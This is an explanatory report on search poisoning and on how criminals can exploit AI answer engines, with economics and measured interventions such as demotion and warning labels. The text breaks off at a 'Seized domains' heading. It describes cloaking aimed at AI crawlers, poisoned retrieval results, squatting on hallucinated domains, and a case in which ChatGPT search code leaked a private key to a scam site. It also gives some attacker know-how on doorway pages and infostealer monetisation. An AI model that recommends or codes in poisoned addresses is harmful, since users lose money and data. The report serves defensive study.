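# Search poisoning and AI answer engines: how criminals are adapting and which interventions carry over

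## What is search poisoning, and how does an answer engine choose its links?

Search poisoning is the manipulation of unpaid search results to bring people to a criminal's site when they are looking for something else, such as a handbag, a bank's login page or a piece of software. It relies on black-hat SEO, which is search engine optimization (getting a page to rank well) by methods that search engines forbid. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), a study of sellers of counterfeit luxury goods, describes the technique as an enticing way to acquire targeted traffic. For example, someone who types the name of a program followed by "download" has already decided to install something, so the criminal only has to supply the file.

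In the past few years, people have begun to get answers to the same questions from answer engines, which search the web and have a language model write one answer with a few linked pages. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. To see how they differ from search engines, we can imagine someone with an overheating computer who uses each to look for a free utility that reads the temperature sensors. The utility, an imaginary one called FanGauge, is on a small, plain website run by its developer, as is common for hobbyists.

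### One poisoned result, from the query to the file

The criminal starts by choosing a query. A good query is popular, has few strong pages competing for it, and comes from people about to act. "Fangauge download" would be a good choice. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) searched Google for black-hat pages using two sets of queries: 2,499 terms tied to illegal or prohibited content, and 9,301 trending searches, which attackers target with unrelated pages. The FanGauge query is closer to the trending kind, since the person typing it isn't looking for anything illicit.

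The next step is a doorway page, which is built or hacked to rank well and send visitors to another site. A criminal can build one cheaply by registering a domain with "fangauge" in it and copying the developer's text and screenshots. But a new domain has no reputation, so the criminal may instead break into a site that already has one, such as a school's or a dentist's, and add pages there. The owner may not notice for months, because no menu on the site links to them.

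Either way, the page needs help to rank higher in search results. Search engines treat a link from another site as a sign of worth, so criminals manufacture links. A link farm is a large network of low-quality sites that link to one another and to the promoted page. Keyword stuffing is cruder and loads the page with terms people search for. Chen and colleagues also describe a technique they call semantic confusion, which mixes copied, legitimate text with the illicit promotion so that most of the text a filter checks is harmless.

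A search engine would drop the page if it detected where visitors end up. Cloaking hides this by showing one page to the search engine's crawler (the program that reads pages for the index) and another to human visitors. The server tells them apart by checking the headers of each request, where a crawler normally identifies itself. The crawler gets an article about FanGauge, while the person with the hot computer gets a redirect. Some cloaked pages redirect only visitors who arrive from a search result, so a site owner who types in the address sees nothing wrong.

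A redirect is an instruction that makes the browser open a different address, often too quickly for anyone to see the first page. Chen and colleagues use "redirection" for a particular abuse of redirects, in which an attacker exploits a flaw in a trusted site so that an address on that site forwards people to the attacker's. The promoted page then inherits the trusted site's credibility in the rankings.

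The chain ends at the landing site, where the fraud or infection takes place. For FanGauge, this site would look like the developer's own page, perhaps slightly more polished, with a large download button. The installer would run an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser cookies and crypto wallets from the computer. It might also include a working copy of the utility, so that the temperatures appear and the visitor suspects nothing.

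Keeping the doorways separate from the landing site helps the criminal keep operating after a takedown. If the search engine removes one doorway, others still lead to the same landing site. If a hosting company shuts down the landing site, the criminal can point the doorways at a new one.

Search poisoning is easy to confuse with several other crimes that reach the same victims by different routes. In malicious advertising, the criminal buys the slot above the results, so the ad company has a customer account, a payment and a chance to inspect the ad before it runs. A phishing email is unsolicited, so the criminal has to invent a reason for the victim to act ("your account is locked"), whereas a poisoned result reaches people who already have a task in mind.

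Poisoning a model's training data is a different attack, in which the attacker plants text that a language model will learn from, long before anyone asks about FanGauge. *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this is feasible at a practical cost, for instance by replacing the content behind web addresses stored in a dataset. The damage stays in the model until someone retrains or corrects it, whereas a poisoned search result does harm only while the page is up and the index still lists it.

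### One question through an answer engine

Now the same person asks an answer engine: "My PC runs hot, where can I safely download FanGauge?" Most people would type a shorter query into a search box. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional ones.

The best account of what happens next comes from Chen and colleagues, who examined five commercial and five open-source answer engines. They ran the open-source engines on their own machines and read the server logs. For the commercial ones, they relied on public documentation and what a user can see. The order of steps below is therefore more certain for the open-source engines than for ChatGPT or Google, though nothing in the companies' descriptions contradicts it.

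The engine's language model first infers what the person wants and determines whether it needs to search or can answer from its stored knowledge. ChatGPT tends to search when an answer has to be current, as with health, finance, or facts about a particular person or place. It may not search for the definition of a word. A request for a download page could go either way, and whether the engine searches matters a good deal in that case.

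If the engine does search, it usually rewrites the question first. Eight of the ten systems clearly did this. OpenAI says on a help page that ChatGPT typically turns the user's question into one or more targeted queries, which it sends to outside search providers. Our example question might become "FanGauge official download" and "FanGauge hardware monitor safe". This makes the criminal's job harder, because the doorway page has to match the rewritten queries instead of the victim's own words, and the rewrite may drop the odd misspellings or long-tail phrases the page was built around. But anyone who can guess the rewritten queries can stuff a page with those instead.

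The engine then runs the rewritten queries against an index, either its own or another company's, and collects candidate pages. According to Luo and colleagues, Perplexity initially relied on Microsoft's Bing and later built its own crawler, index and ranking. OpenAI says on its help page for workplace and university accounts that ChatGPT may share search queries with Bing after removing anything that identifies the user. Some engines can also limit a search to a curated set of domains. Using several indexes makes it harder for one poisoned source to dominate, but it also gives criminals more places to insert one.

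The engine re-ranks what it has fetched, scoring each page for relevance and throwing most of them away. Only then does the language model write. Luo and colleagues put the whole arrangement in one line:

M(Q || S(Q)) = R

Q is the query, S(Q) is what the search returns, and the two bars mean that the system joins them into a single input. M is the language model and R is its response. An attacker who publishes pages changes S(Q) to S′(Q), which changes the response to R′ but leaves M unchanged. Someone with little money can therefore carry out the attack. Luo and colleagues assume an adversary who can buy a few domains, build websites, post on public platforms and do some search optimization, but who never touches the model or the company's servers.

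Last, the engine attaches its links. A cited page is a page that the answer links to as a source or recommendation. Luo and colleagues divide a typical response into three parts: the answer itself, the references cited after each paragraph or item, and a fuller list of every page the engine accessed, which the user normally has to click to see. When they tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant, it showed only the answer and its references.

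Each of these steps can stop a poisoned page, and Chen and colleagues found that retrieval, the fetching and re-ranking of pages, stops by far the most. But each step also gives people something to optimize for, and a trade called generative engine optimization (GEO) has grown up around this. GEO means writing and placing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. It can be honest. FanGauge's developer would be doing GEO by adding a clear sentence that says which site is official, and so would a criminal who wrote the same sentence on a fake site.

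Cloaking could also work against an answer engine, because the engine reads pages by machine, either directly or through an index that a crawler filled. If the doorway page detects the machine, the model gets the tidy article to summarise, while the person who clicks the citation gets the redirect. The model could therefore describe the cited page accurately and still send the reader to a harmful site.

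### Recalled addresses and retrieved ones

So far the engine has searched. Suppose it decides not to, and answers from the model's stored knowledge. It may still give an address.

A recalled address is one that the model produces from its training. This usually works for a large company's site, because the training text contained the address many times. FanGauge's site may have appeared in only a handful of forum posts, so the model can produce a plausible address, such as the product's name followed by ".com", even if the developer never owned that domain. This is called hallucination, and it can happen without any criminal involvement. It becomes dangerous when somebody notices the invented address and registers it. Recalled addresses can also be out of date. Luo and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4 whose knowledge stopped in October 2023. If FanGauge's developer had let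 a domain lapse the following year, that model would keep recommending it even after someone else had bought it.

A retrieved address comes from an index, so a page existed there when a crawler last visited. The address can be harmful if someone planted a malicious page for searches to find, or if a legitimate page has changed owners or been hacked since the crawl.

Retrieved and invented addresses need different remedies. Whoever runs the index can delete a poisoned page so that later searches of that index don't return it. An invented address has no entry to delete, so the company behind the answer engine has to check addresses before the answer appears or correct the model, or someone well-meaning has to register the domain first. The attacker's work also differs. Getting a page retrieved requires the usual work of raising its search ranking, while exploiting an invented address requires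 guessing what the model will make up and paying for the domain.

A single answer can cite a genuine page and still give a bad address in its text. An engine may find and cite the developer's real site, then write a slightly wrong address from memory. Or it may cite a harmless page, such as a forum thread about overheating, and copy a link to the fake download that a commenter posted there. Anyone counting bad links in AI answers therefore has to decide whether to count only the cited pages or every address in the text.

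Addresses can also appear inside generated code, where few people would think to check them. Luo and colleagues recount a case from November 2024 in which a developer lost about $2,500 after running code that ChatGPT search had written. The code sent the developer's private key to a site posing as an interface to Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and thieves took the money within half an hour.

### Ten results or one answer

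On a conventional results page, the person looking for FanGauge sees about ten entries, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text. The developer's plain site might be first, followed by a couple of big download portals, a review, a forum thread and a video, with a doorway page promising the latest version at number four. The visitor may well click on the doorway page, but the real site is on the same screen, and seeing two pages that claim to be official might make a careful person stop.

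The answer engine instead replies with a short recommendation. It says that FanGauge is a free temperature monitor and that the safest place to get it is the developer's site, then offers a link and perhaps two small citations. In Chen and colleagues' illustration comparing the two designs, the engine gathers ten references and shows three. Users have to click a button to see the other candidates and any disagreement among them, if they are available at all. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises people to open a cited source to check it. That advice is sensible for a fact about history but awkward for a download, because opening the source is the risky step.

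Criminals therefore have fewer places to compete for, but each is probably worth more. The fourth result on a search page still gets some visitors, while a page that the engine reads but leaves out of its answer gets almost none. A page that is included appears as the engine's recommendation, with nothing beside it for the user to compare it with.

### Which systems people use

By the end of 2026, a large part of the public looks things up this way. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, up by 200 million in two months, and that its search-like queries amount to roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Fry counts a search each time a question sends ChatGPT to the web, so a request to define a term does not qualify. The comparison with Google is uncertain. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%*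 (2026), a Chinese news report relaying The Verge, notes that Fry gave no source for the Google figure, and Schwartz found the claim surprising because Google describes its own search volume as the highest ever.

Google's answer engines operate on at least the same scale. Chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026. By then Google had combined it with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, in a single search experience. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the separate Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Rijo also cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore for seven assistants in the United States. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%.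 Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures. Perplexity is much smaller, with 169 million monthly visits in September 2025 against 5.9 billion for ChatGPT, according to Chen and colleagues.

The analytics company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, according to Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. OpenAI's search also probably relies on Bing for a large part of its results, alongside an index of its own, 凤凰网 reports. Bing has only about 5% of the search market, by a figure that Schwartz quotes, but a doorway page that ranks well on Bing could now be much more valuable to criminals than that share suggests, provided it survives the re-ranking.

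## How does a poisoned search result make money?

A click on the fake FanGauge page makes money only when someone sells the visitor something, charges their card or steals data from their computer. Often someone else built the doorway page. A scam's value chain is the sequence of services it needs, from attracting visitors to collecting the money.

### Who does what

In the 1990s, a single spammer typically sent the email, collected addresses, built the shop, found a host, registered domains, stored the stock, took payments and answered customers, according to *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015). By the time of that survey, a dozen different parties might share the work.

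Many of these scams revolved around an affiliate programme, a business that builds the online shop, takes card payments, arranges delivery and handles complaints. Independent affiliates do the advertising, through spam or search poisoning, and earn a commission on each sale. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, divides the process into three stages in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011): advertising, "click support" (the domains and servers that turn a click into a web page) and realization (payment and delivery). When affiliates advertise through search, the programme typically hosts the shop too, so they can concentrate on getting doorway pages to rank.

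Other businesses supply the rest of what the scam needs. Registrars sell the domain names and hosting companies rent out servers, though criminals also use hacked machines. A payment processor connects the shop to a bank that accepts cards. Another supplier provides what the scam delivers, such as pills, handbags or malware.

This division of labour saves money on both sides. An affiliate who is good at ranking pages doesn't need to understand card processing or buy stock. The programme pays only for sales, so it doesn't have to guess which kind of advertising will work, and an unsuccessful affiliate costs it almost nothing. Affiliates can also change programmes easily. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*, the security researcher Brett Stone-Gross found a 43% overlap between the affiliates of several fake antivirus groups and those of a large pharmacy operation. Malware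 sellers specialise for similar reasons. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) argues that most criminals lack the skill to write malware, spread it and profit from it while defenders keep adapting.

But anyone who buys a service can lose the supplier. If few suppliers offer it and finding another is slow or expensive, that link is a chokepoint. The best-known example is the bank that accepts card payments for illegal goods. Where there are many suppliers, the market helps criminals recover. MegaD, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, resumed its original operation within a month of a takedown, and Thomas and colleagues point out that botnet owners can buy more infected machines. They also caution that it isn't clear how many criminals use these markets. People who do everything themselves have no reason to advertise on the forums that researchers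 watch.

### When it pays

For any period, say a month, the criminal's profit is:

profit = (V × c × m) − P − R

V is the number of visits to the landing site, and c is the conversion rate, the share of those visits that end in a sale or an infection. The margin, m, is what the criminal keeps from each sale or infection after paying for goods, commissions and fees. P is the cost of placement, which covers domains, hacked sites, links and text. R is the cost of replacing whatever the criminal loses to takedowns. As long as the result stays well above zero, the criminal can treat the loss of many doorway pages as a business expense.

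For a rough idea of the first part, we can use two figures that Wang and colleagues published on counterfeit luxury goods. A copy of a $2,400 handbag sells for $250 and can cost as little as $20 to make. At a fake Chanel store, they estimated one sale per 151 visits. Therefore:

($250 − $20) / 151 ≈ $1.52

So a visit is worth about $1.50 before commissions, shipping, card fees, placement and replacement. The figures come from different goods and stores, and nobody knows the fake Chanel store's average order value. The conversion rate is probably too high because it relies on order numbers, which the store issues before customers pay, so it counts people who gave up at the last step.

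*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis et al., 2012) checked the same method against the sales records of two pharmacy programmes and found that real turnover was 8% to 35% lower than estimated. If the estimate for the fake Chanel store was too high by a similar margin, a visit would be worth between $1.00 and $1.40. Even at $1.00, a $10 domain would pay for itself after ten visits.

Placement is often cheap too. In the price list that Thomas and colleagues compiled, an English article of 250 to 500 words with chosen keywords cost $2 to $4, and a month's use of 150 proxies (machines that hide where a connection comes from) cost $25. These prices are over a decade old, and a criminal would now probably have a language model write the article.

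Each kind of intervention changes a different part of the sum:

- When a search engine demotes a doorway page or puts a warning beside it, V falls.
- A browser or antivirus program that blocks the fake installer lowers c.
- Cutting a shop off from card payments also lowers c, because people who want to buy find that their cards don't work. It can reduce m as well, if the shop has to accept a bank with higher fees, and it raises R.
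- Seizing the landing site's domain reduces V until the criminal points the doorways at another one. After that, the main effect is on R.
- Making the criminal's supplies more expensive raises P. Thomas and colleagues report that Google raised the price of fake accounts by 30–40% when it restricted the cheap phone numbers that sellers used to register them.

An arrest can shut down one criminal business, but competitors may take over its customers. In 2013, Russian police arrested the alleged creator of Blackhole, a popular kit for infecting browsers. A series of new kits then replaced it.

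### Coverage, reaction time and replacement cost

Two interventions can change the same term by very different amounts. Three measures help to explain why.

Coverage is the share of a given kind of criminal asset that an intervention reaches. If a campaign has 100 doorway pages and the search engine demotes 30 of them, coverage is 30%. Reaction time is how long an asset earns money before the intervention reaches it.

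A simple model shows how these two combine. Suppose every doorway page would earn steadily for L days if nobody interfered, and an intervention reaches a share k of them after t days. It then removes this share of the campaign's earnings:

k × (1 − t / L)

A search engine can do more damage to a campaign by catching some of its doorways early than by catching all of them late. If the doorways would otherwise last 60 days, catching half of them on day 30 cuts the campaign's earnings by a quarter, and catching the same half on day 3 cuts them by nearly 48%. Catching all of them on day 55 cuts earnings by only about 8%.

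The model doesn't account for criminals putting up new pages in response. Replacement cost is the money and time needed to replace what the intervention took away. Domains are much cheaper and faster to replace than to seize. Wang and colleagues estimate that a new domain costs a few dollars and that the legal process to seize one costs 50 to 100 times as much. A campaign can register a new name in minutes and have it ranking within a day, while a court may take weeks to consider the claim.

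Coverage can be misleading if every asset is counted equally. Some doorways rank first for popular queries and others get almost no visitors, so an intervention that reaches 10% of them might remove most of the traffic or hardly any. The same is true of affiliates, as the pharmacy records show.

### Pills and handbags

Unlicensed pharmacies have the best-documented finances in this business. The owners of two Russian affiliate programmes, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, fell out, and hackers on each side (or their sympathisers) leaked the other's data. McCoy and colleagues analysed these leaks along with the records of SpamIt, GlavMed's sister programme for email spammers. Together, the three programmes had sold more than $185 million worth of drugs.

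GlavMed is the most relevant of the three because its affiliates mainly used search. Between January 2007 and April 2010, it took $81 million from about 700,000 orders, or roughly $115 each. Repeat orders brought in 27% of its revenue. The researchers placed several hundred orders themselves and almost always received a product, though they couldn't vouch for its quality. Such pharmacies therefore weren't just stealing card numbers, as some people had assumed, and satisfied customers had no reason to complain to a bank or the police.

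Search also seems to have brought a wider range of customers than email. GlavMed sold more treatments for acne and baldness than SpamIt did, and McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because an affiliate can target searches for a particular condition. A spammer sends everyone the same advertisement, usually for erectile dysfunction pills.

The records also help settle a disagreement about the size of the trade. McCoy and colleagues quote earlier estimates of 86,000 orders a month across seven leading programmes and, by a different technique, more than 640,000 for online pharmacies. GlavMed's records work out at about 17,500 orders a month, so it would take more than 36 programmes of that size to reach the higher figure. There were tens of programmes, but GlavMed was one of the big ones, so that figure looks much too high.

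Most of the revenue from pharmacy affiliate programs went to people other than the owners. RX-Promotion had sales of $7.8 million from March to September 2010, according to its accounts. Affiliates took 38.1% of that, goods and shipping 17.6%, and payment processing 13.2%. The owners kept 16.3%. GlavMed's operators described keeping a similar share, between 10% and 20%, in their chat logs. Customers of GlavMed and SpamIt paid about 25 times the supply cost for Viagra.

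RX-Promotion spent only 1.5% of its revenue on domains. If seizures had doubled that spending without reducing sales, the owners' share of revenue would have fallen from 16.3% to 14.8%, probably too little to make them close the business. Payment problems hurt far more. For about three months in 2010, RX-Promotion couldn't process card payments for controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers. It lost sales, paid large fines and had to pay affiliates a higher average commission, because the drugs it could still sell had higher commission rates. In at least one of those months it made a loss.

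Affiliates' earnings were very uneven. Half of GlavMed's affiliates earned less than $292 a year. The biggest earner across the programmes, known as "webplanet", made $4.6 million and advertised on the web instead of by email. In each programme, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of the revenue. McCoy and colleagues calculate that stopping the top three to ten affiliates would affect 25–40% of a programme's revenue.

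Wang and colleagues suspect that, in the counterfeit luxury trade, whoever ran the search poisoning campaign hired a supplier and a payment processor directly instead of using an affiliate programme. One campaign ran more than ninety stores selling thirty brands, so it could move its visitors to other goods if one brand's lawyers caused problems. A single supplier delivered more than 250,000 items in nine months. Thomas and colleagues estimate that, at a typical price of $200, this would come to $68 million a year in sales.

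### Fake antivirus and paid installs

Fake antivirus software, which peaked from 2008 to 2011, falsely warned people that their computers were full of malware and offered to remove it for $60 to $80. According to Thomas and colleagues, 2.2% of the people who saw these warnings paid, and some of the largest programmes took in over $130 million between 2008 and 2010.

The buyers paid by card, and many later realised they had been cheated and asked their bank to reverse the charge. A seller with too many of these reversals, or chargebacks, would have lost its payment processing and with it all its sales. Steigerwald, Vigna and colleagues found in *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (2011) that sellers therefore granted more refunds when chargebacks rose.

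Fake antivirus sellers also needed a steady supply of computers to show the warning on. Some of their affiliates got these through pay-per-install services, which sell infected machines by the thousand. The service first gets a small program called a dropper onto each machine, by whatever means works, and the dropper then downloads whatever the buyer has paid to install. Caballero and colleagues found that these services charged $100–180 per thousand machines in the United States and Britain, $20–160 elsewhere in Europe and less than $10 in the rest of the world. The researchers examined over a million installers from these services, and MIT Technology Review's *Most malware tied to pay per install market* (2011) reports that 12 of the world's 20 most common types of malware were being spread through them.

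Fake antivirus sellers have good reason to pay those prices. If 1,000 American computers displayed the warning and 2.2% of their owners paid $60 to $80, sales would total $1,320 to $1,760, while the installs would cost at most $180. Refunds, commissions and failed installs would lower the real return, but the gap between sales and cost is large.

Pay-per-install also has a more respectable-looking branch, in which commercial networks pay the distributors of free software to bundle other programs with it. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* describes four of the largest networks, whose customers mostly sold programs that inject advertisements, change browser settings or promise to clean up a computer. These customers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per install, and the networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times the number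 for malware. A fake FanGauge download could therefore have earned money without containing anything that its distributor would call malware.

### What an infection can earn now

The installer in the FanGauge example carries an infostealer, so criminals can profit even if the person who runs it never buys anything. They call the data stolen from one computer a log. The browser cookies in a log can be as useful as the passwords. Websites use some cookies to recognize a browser that has already logged in, so a thief who loads them into another browser may get into the account without a password or a code from the owner's phone.

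A thief can make money from one log in several ways. They might empty the crypto wallets, then sell the remaining passwords in bulk. If the computer's owner used it for work, the log may contain a way into their employer's network, which is worth more to a different buyer. Some criminals specialise in reselling this access, often to ransomware gangs, who lock a company's files and demand payment. The company may pay far more than the person who clicked on the poisoned result could have.

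Cryptomining uses the victim's processor and electricity to earn cryptocurrency. Each machine earns little, so the criminal needs many of them and has to keep the malware running unnoticed. Cryptomining would be a poor choice for the fake FanGauge, because people who install a temperature monitor are likely to notice that their processor is running hot.

Stealing cryptocurrency can bring in much more per victim than a counterfeit sale does. The developer who ran ChatGPT's code in November 2024 lost about $2,500. By the handbag calculation, a counterfeit store needs around 1,600 visits to take in that much, so a page that finds one such victim in every 1,600 visits would match the store's takings per visit, without any goods to make or ship.

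It's harder to put a price on an ordinary infection. Forum sellers advertise logs and network access, but an advertised price is weak evidence of what buyers pay. Thomas and colleagues found that most of the leading services for solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots) charged $1 to $2 per thousand, while others asked for $20 or more. They also cite doubts about stolen cards offered for far less than their supposed balance. An average price for logs would probably be misleading anyway, since most contain little of value and a few contain a full wallet or a company login. The pay-per-install prices from 2011 can't be used instead, because those buyers were paying to run their own malware, whereas a log contains data that has already been stolen.

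### Which of these still need a bank?

The older scams needed customers to pay, and customers expected to use a card. Thomas and colleagues report that 95% of payments in more than a million transactions with pharmacy programmes went through Visa or Mastercard. Most of the newer ways to earn money don't involve a customer.

| Way of earning | Where the money comes from | Does the criminal need a bank that accepts cards? |
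|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed pharmacies | Customers | Yes, for nearly all sales |
| Counterfeit goods | Customers | Yes |
| Fake antivirus | Victims who believe the warning | Yes |
| Criminal pay-per-install | Other criminals | Usually not; they can pay in digital currencies |
| Infostealer logs and network access | Other criminals | Usually not |
| Cryptomining | Newly earned cryptocurrency | No |
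| Crypto theft | The victim's wallet | No |

A thief usually needs an exchange to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the exchange may use a bank. But this happens after the theft, and the thief can wait or choose another exchange. A pharmacy, by contrast, needs working card processing for every sale.

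## Did demoting results, warning users and seizing domains work?

Pharmacies, counterfeit stores and fake antivirus sellers needed visitors as much as they needed a bank. Google could cut off those visitors by pushing a doorway page down the rankings, dropping it from the index or putting a warning beside it. The owners of counterfeited brands couldn't change the rankings, so they seized the stores' domain names through the courts. Between 2010 and 2015, several research groups measured how well these methods worked. Each method sometimes hurt individual stores or campaigns, but most of the trade escaped or recovered within weeks.

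### Counting a counterfeiter's sales from outside

The most thorough of these studies is *Search + Seizure*. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, Wang and colleagues collected the top 100 Google results for search terms that counterfeiters were targeting. They used 100 terms for each of 16 categories of goods. Most categories were single brands, such as Louis Vuitton or Nike, but a few, such as sunglasses, combined several brands.

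Their software then visited each result twice, once posing as a person who had clicked and once as Google's crawler, and compared the two pages. This catches ordinary cloaking, but many luxury doorways used a newer trick. They gave everyone the same page, with a script that covered the browser window with the store. A crawler that didn't run the script would find only the keywords underneath. To catch these doorways, a second program loaded a sample of the pages as a real browser would. When the researchers checked about 1,800 results by hand, the system had missed 21 links to stores and raised no false alarms.

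Over eight months, researchers counted 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through 27,000 doorways to 7,484 stores. A result that stayed up for a month was counted about thirty times, so the total measures how much exposure the criminals got. In the five worst categories, poisoned results at some point made up 31% to 42% of the top 100.

To find out who was behind the pages, the researchers labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier to recognise patterns in the code of each campaign's pages. It correctly classified 87% of the labelled pages that weren't used to train it. After more rounds of checking and retraining, they identified 52 campaigns, which accounted for 58% of the poisoned results but only 11% of the stores.

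The researchers estimated sales from the stores' order numbers, which run in sequence. If one test order is number 1,200 and another a week later is number 1,270, customers have created about 70 orders in between. They placed 1,408 test orders at 290 stores, always stopping before payment. Abandoned orders inflate the totals, but a sudden change in the rate should still show up.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it is observational. Google and the brands chose which sites to act against and when, so something else may have caused any fall in orders after an intervention.

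### Demotion

The campaign the researchers called KEY shows how hard the causes are to separate. It was the largest they identified, with 1,980 doorways and 97 stores. In mid-December 2013, most of its results disappeared from the top 100, and orders at the stores the researchers were sampling slowed soon afterwards.

Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the doorways, KEY's operators had stopped promoting them, or the warnings that Google had put on about half of the remaining results had driven people away. When they tried to buy from KEY's stores after the drop, the stores had stopped processing orders. The stores may have stopped because they had lost their visitors, but the stoppage could also explain the whole decline, since an operator who has lost a supplier or a bank has little reason to keep working on rankings.

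Orders rose and fell with search visibility in the three other campaigns the researchers examined this way. Visibility therefore seems to bring sales, so a search engine should be able to reduce sales by removing that visibility. The study doesn't establish how often Google reduced sales this way.

It's also unclear how far down the search results a page has to be pushed for demotion to work. A campaign called MOONKIS had almost nothing in the top 10 for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds of results further down and its orders stayed high. Wang and colleagues infer that Google would have had to push it out of the top 100. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) cites earlier research that points to a lower threshold. In that research, 98.8% of users clicked on results in the first ten positions, so moving a doorway to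 the second page should be nearly as effective as deleting it.

MOONKIS may well have been on the first page instead, for searches that the researchers weren't checking. This seems more likely, given how few people look past the first page. The researchers followed only 100 search terms in each category. The visitor logs they could read for one fake Chanel store listed 174 doorway domains, and their daily searches had found only 83 of them.

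Leontiadis and colleagues studied demotion over a longer period and in a different trade, online pharmacies. From April 2010 to September 2013, they tracked Google's results for 218 drug-related searches and recorded which results were hacked sites that redirected visitors elsewhere, usually to an unlicensed pharmacy. These sites made up around 30% of results in late 2010 and nearly 60% in late 2012. They were the most common kind of result even for innocent searches like "prozac side effects". Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results.

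On 23 February 2011, in the middle of this rise, Google changed its ranking algorithm to demote low-quality pages. Leontiadis and colleagues compared the 30 days before with the 30 days after and found a 2.3% drop in redirecting results. The drop is unlikely to be chance, and its timing makes Google's change the obvious cause. But the share of redirecting results rose by 15.5% between April and June, so the attackers had apparently worked out how to rank well under the new algorithm within about four months.

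A browser normally sends a website the address of the page the visitor came from, in a field called the referrer. Hacked sites used it to identify visitors from Google and read what they had searched for. Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google gradually removed the search terms from the referrer. Redirecting results still increased by 9.9%, although the change should have broken many of the redirects. Google had announced it well in advance because legitimate sites relied on the same information, and the notice gave criminals time to prepare too.

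The share finally began to fall in 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had all switched to encrypted searches that hid the terms as well. Leontiadis and colleagues say they can't affirm that the browsers caused this. Part of the fall reflected a change of method, as direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common and some hacked sites moved to tricks that the researchers' crawler didn't detect. They estimate that these undetected sites made up at most 7% of all results in 2013. Redirects had fallen by roughly 20 percentage points, so some of the improvement was probably real.

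### Warning labels

Google has used two kinds of warning, one much stronger than the other. Since 2008, it has put "This site may harm your computer" under results that are on Safe Browsing, its list of phishing and malware pages, and shown a full-page warning to anyone who clicks. In 2010 it introduced the weaker label, "This site may be hacked". Users who click on a result with that label go straight to the site.

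A doorway to a counterfeit store would normally get only the weaker label, because the store doesn't infect visitors' computers. Most of the doorways in *Search + Seizure* were hacked sites, yet only 2.5% of the poisoned results carried the label. One reason is that Google labelled only a site's home page, and the poisoned page was usually deeper in the site. The bigger problem was the sites Google hadn't flagged at all. Labelling every poisoned result on the sites it had flagged would have raised the number of labelled results only from 68,193 to 102,104, which is still under 4% of poisoned results.

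Google was also slow to label doorways. Wang and colleagues saw 694 doorways both before and after they got the label, and these had been working for an average of 13 to 32 days before getting it. The range is wide because a doorway can drop out of the results for a while and come back labelled. Another 588 already had the label when they first appeared, so Google had caught some of them earlier.

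The 2.5% already accounts for this delay because the researchers counted results day by day. Even if the label had stopped every click, it would have removed about 2.5% of the campaigns' exposure. The study did not measure how many clicks the label stopped.

Safe Browsing reacted faster, but the attackers it faced also moved faster. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, studied GR, a botnet of hacked websites that poisoned searches for trending topics, mostly to sell fake antivirus software. They wrote to about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them the code, which they used to join the network and monitor it from the inside. They compared what they learned with search results they had already been collecting in 2011.

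At its peak, over ten days in April 2011, GR produced 58% of the cloaked results that the researchers found for trending searches. Once a poisoned result appeared for a search term, many others followed. Within 24 hours, the number of poisoned results without a warning rose from 374 to 1,089. Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting them.

Two days is short compared with the weeks that a counterfeit store got, but people lose interest in a news story quickly. If searches for a story last three days and Google flags every poisoned result after two, the campaign loses a third of its earnings by the formula k × (1 − t / L).

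In February 2011, John, Yu and colleagues ran 120 searches on Google and Bing for *deSEO* (2011) and found at least one malicious link in the top 100 results for 36% of the searches. Neither Firefox, which used Safe Browsing, nor Internet Explorer, which had its own blocklist, blocked any of the links.

Half of the search terms behind the 36% figure came from the attackers' own pages, so it isn't a share of everyone's searches. For the other half, which were ordinary trending topics, the figure was 27%. All the links matched two patterns of web address that the researchers had derived from known campaigns. The result therefore shows that browsers were missing certain live campaigns completely, but not what share of all malicious links they missed.

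John and colleagues also saw what seems to have been a well-targeted block. In the autumn of 2010, they followed a campaign that had hacked over 5,000 sites and sent visitors from all of them through two redirect servers. Traffic peaked on 2 September and then suddenly collapsed. The researchers believe browsers had blacklisted the redirect server, though they infer this only from the traffic. On 7 September the operators moved the server to a new domain, and the visitors came back.

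If they are right, the block covered a large part of the campaign at once, which labelling doorways one at a time had not done. But it came almost four weeks after the campaign began, and the criminals got around it with one new domain name after losing about five days of traffic. They went on to reach an estimated 81,000 victims before the servers stopped working in late October.

### Seized domains

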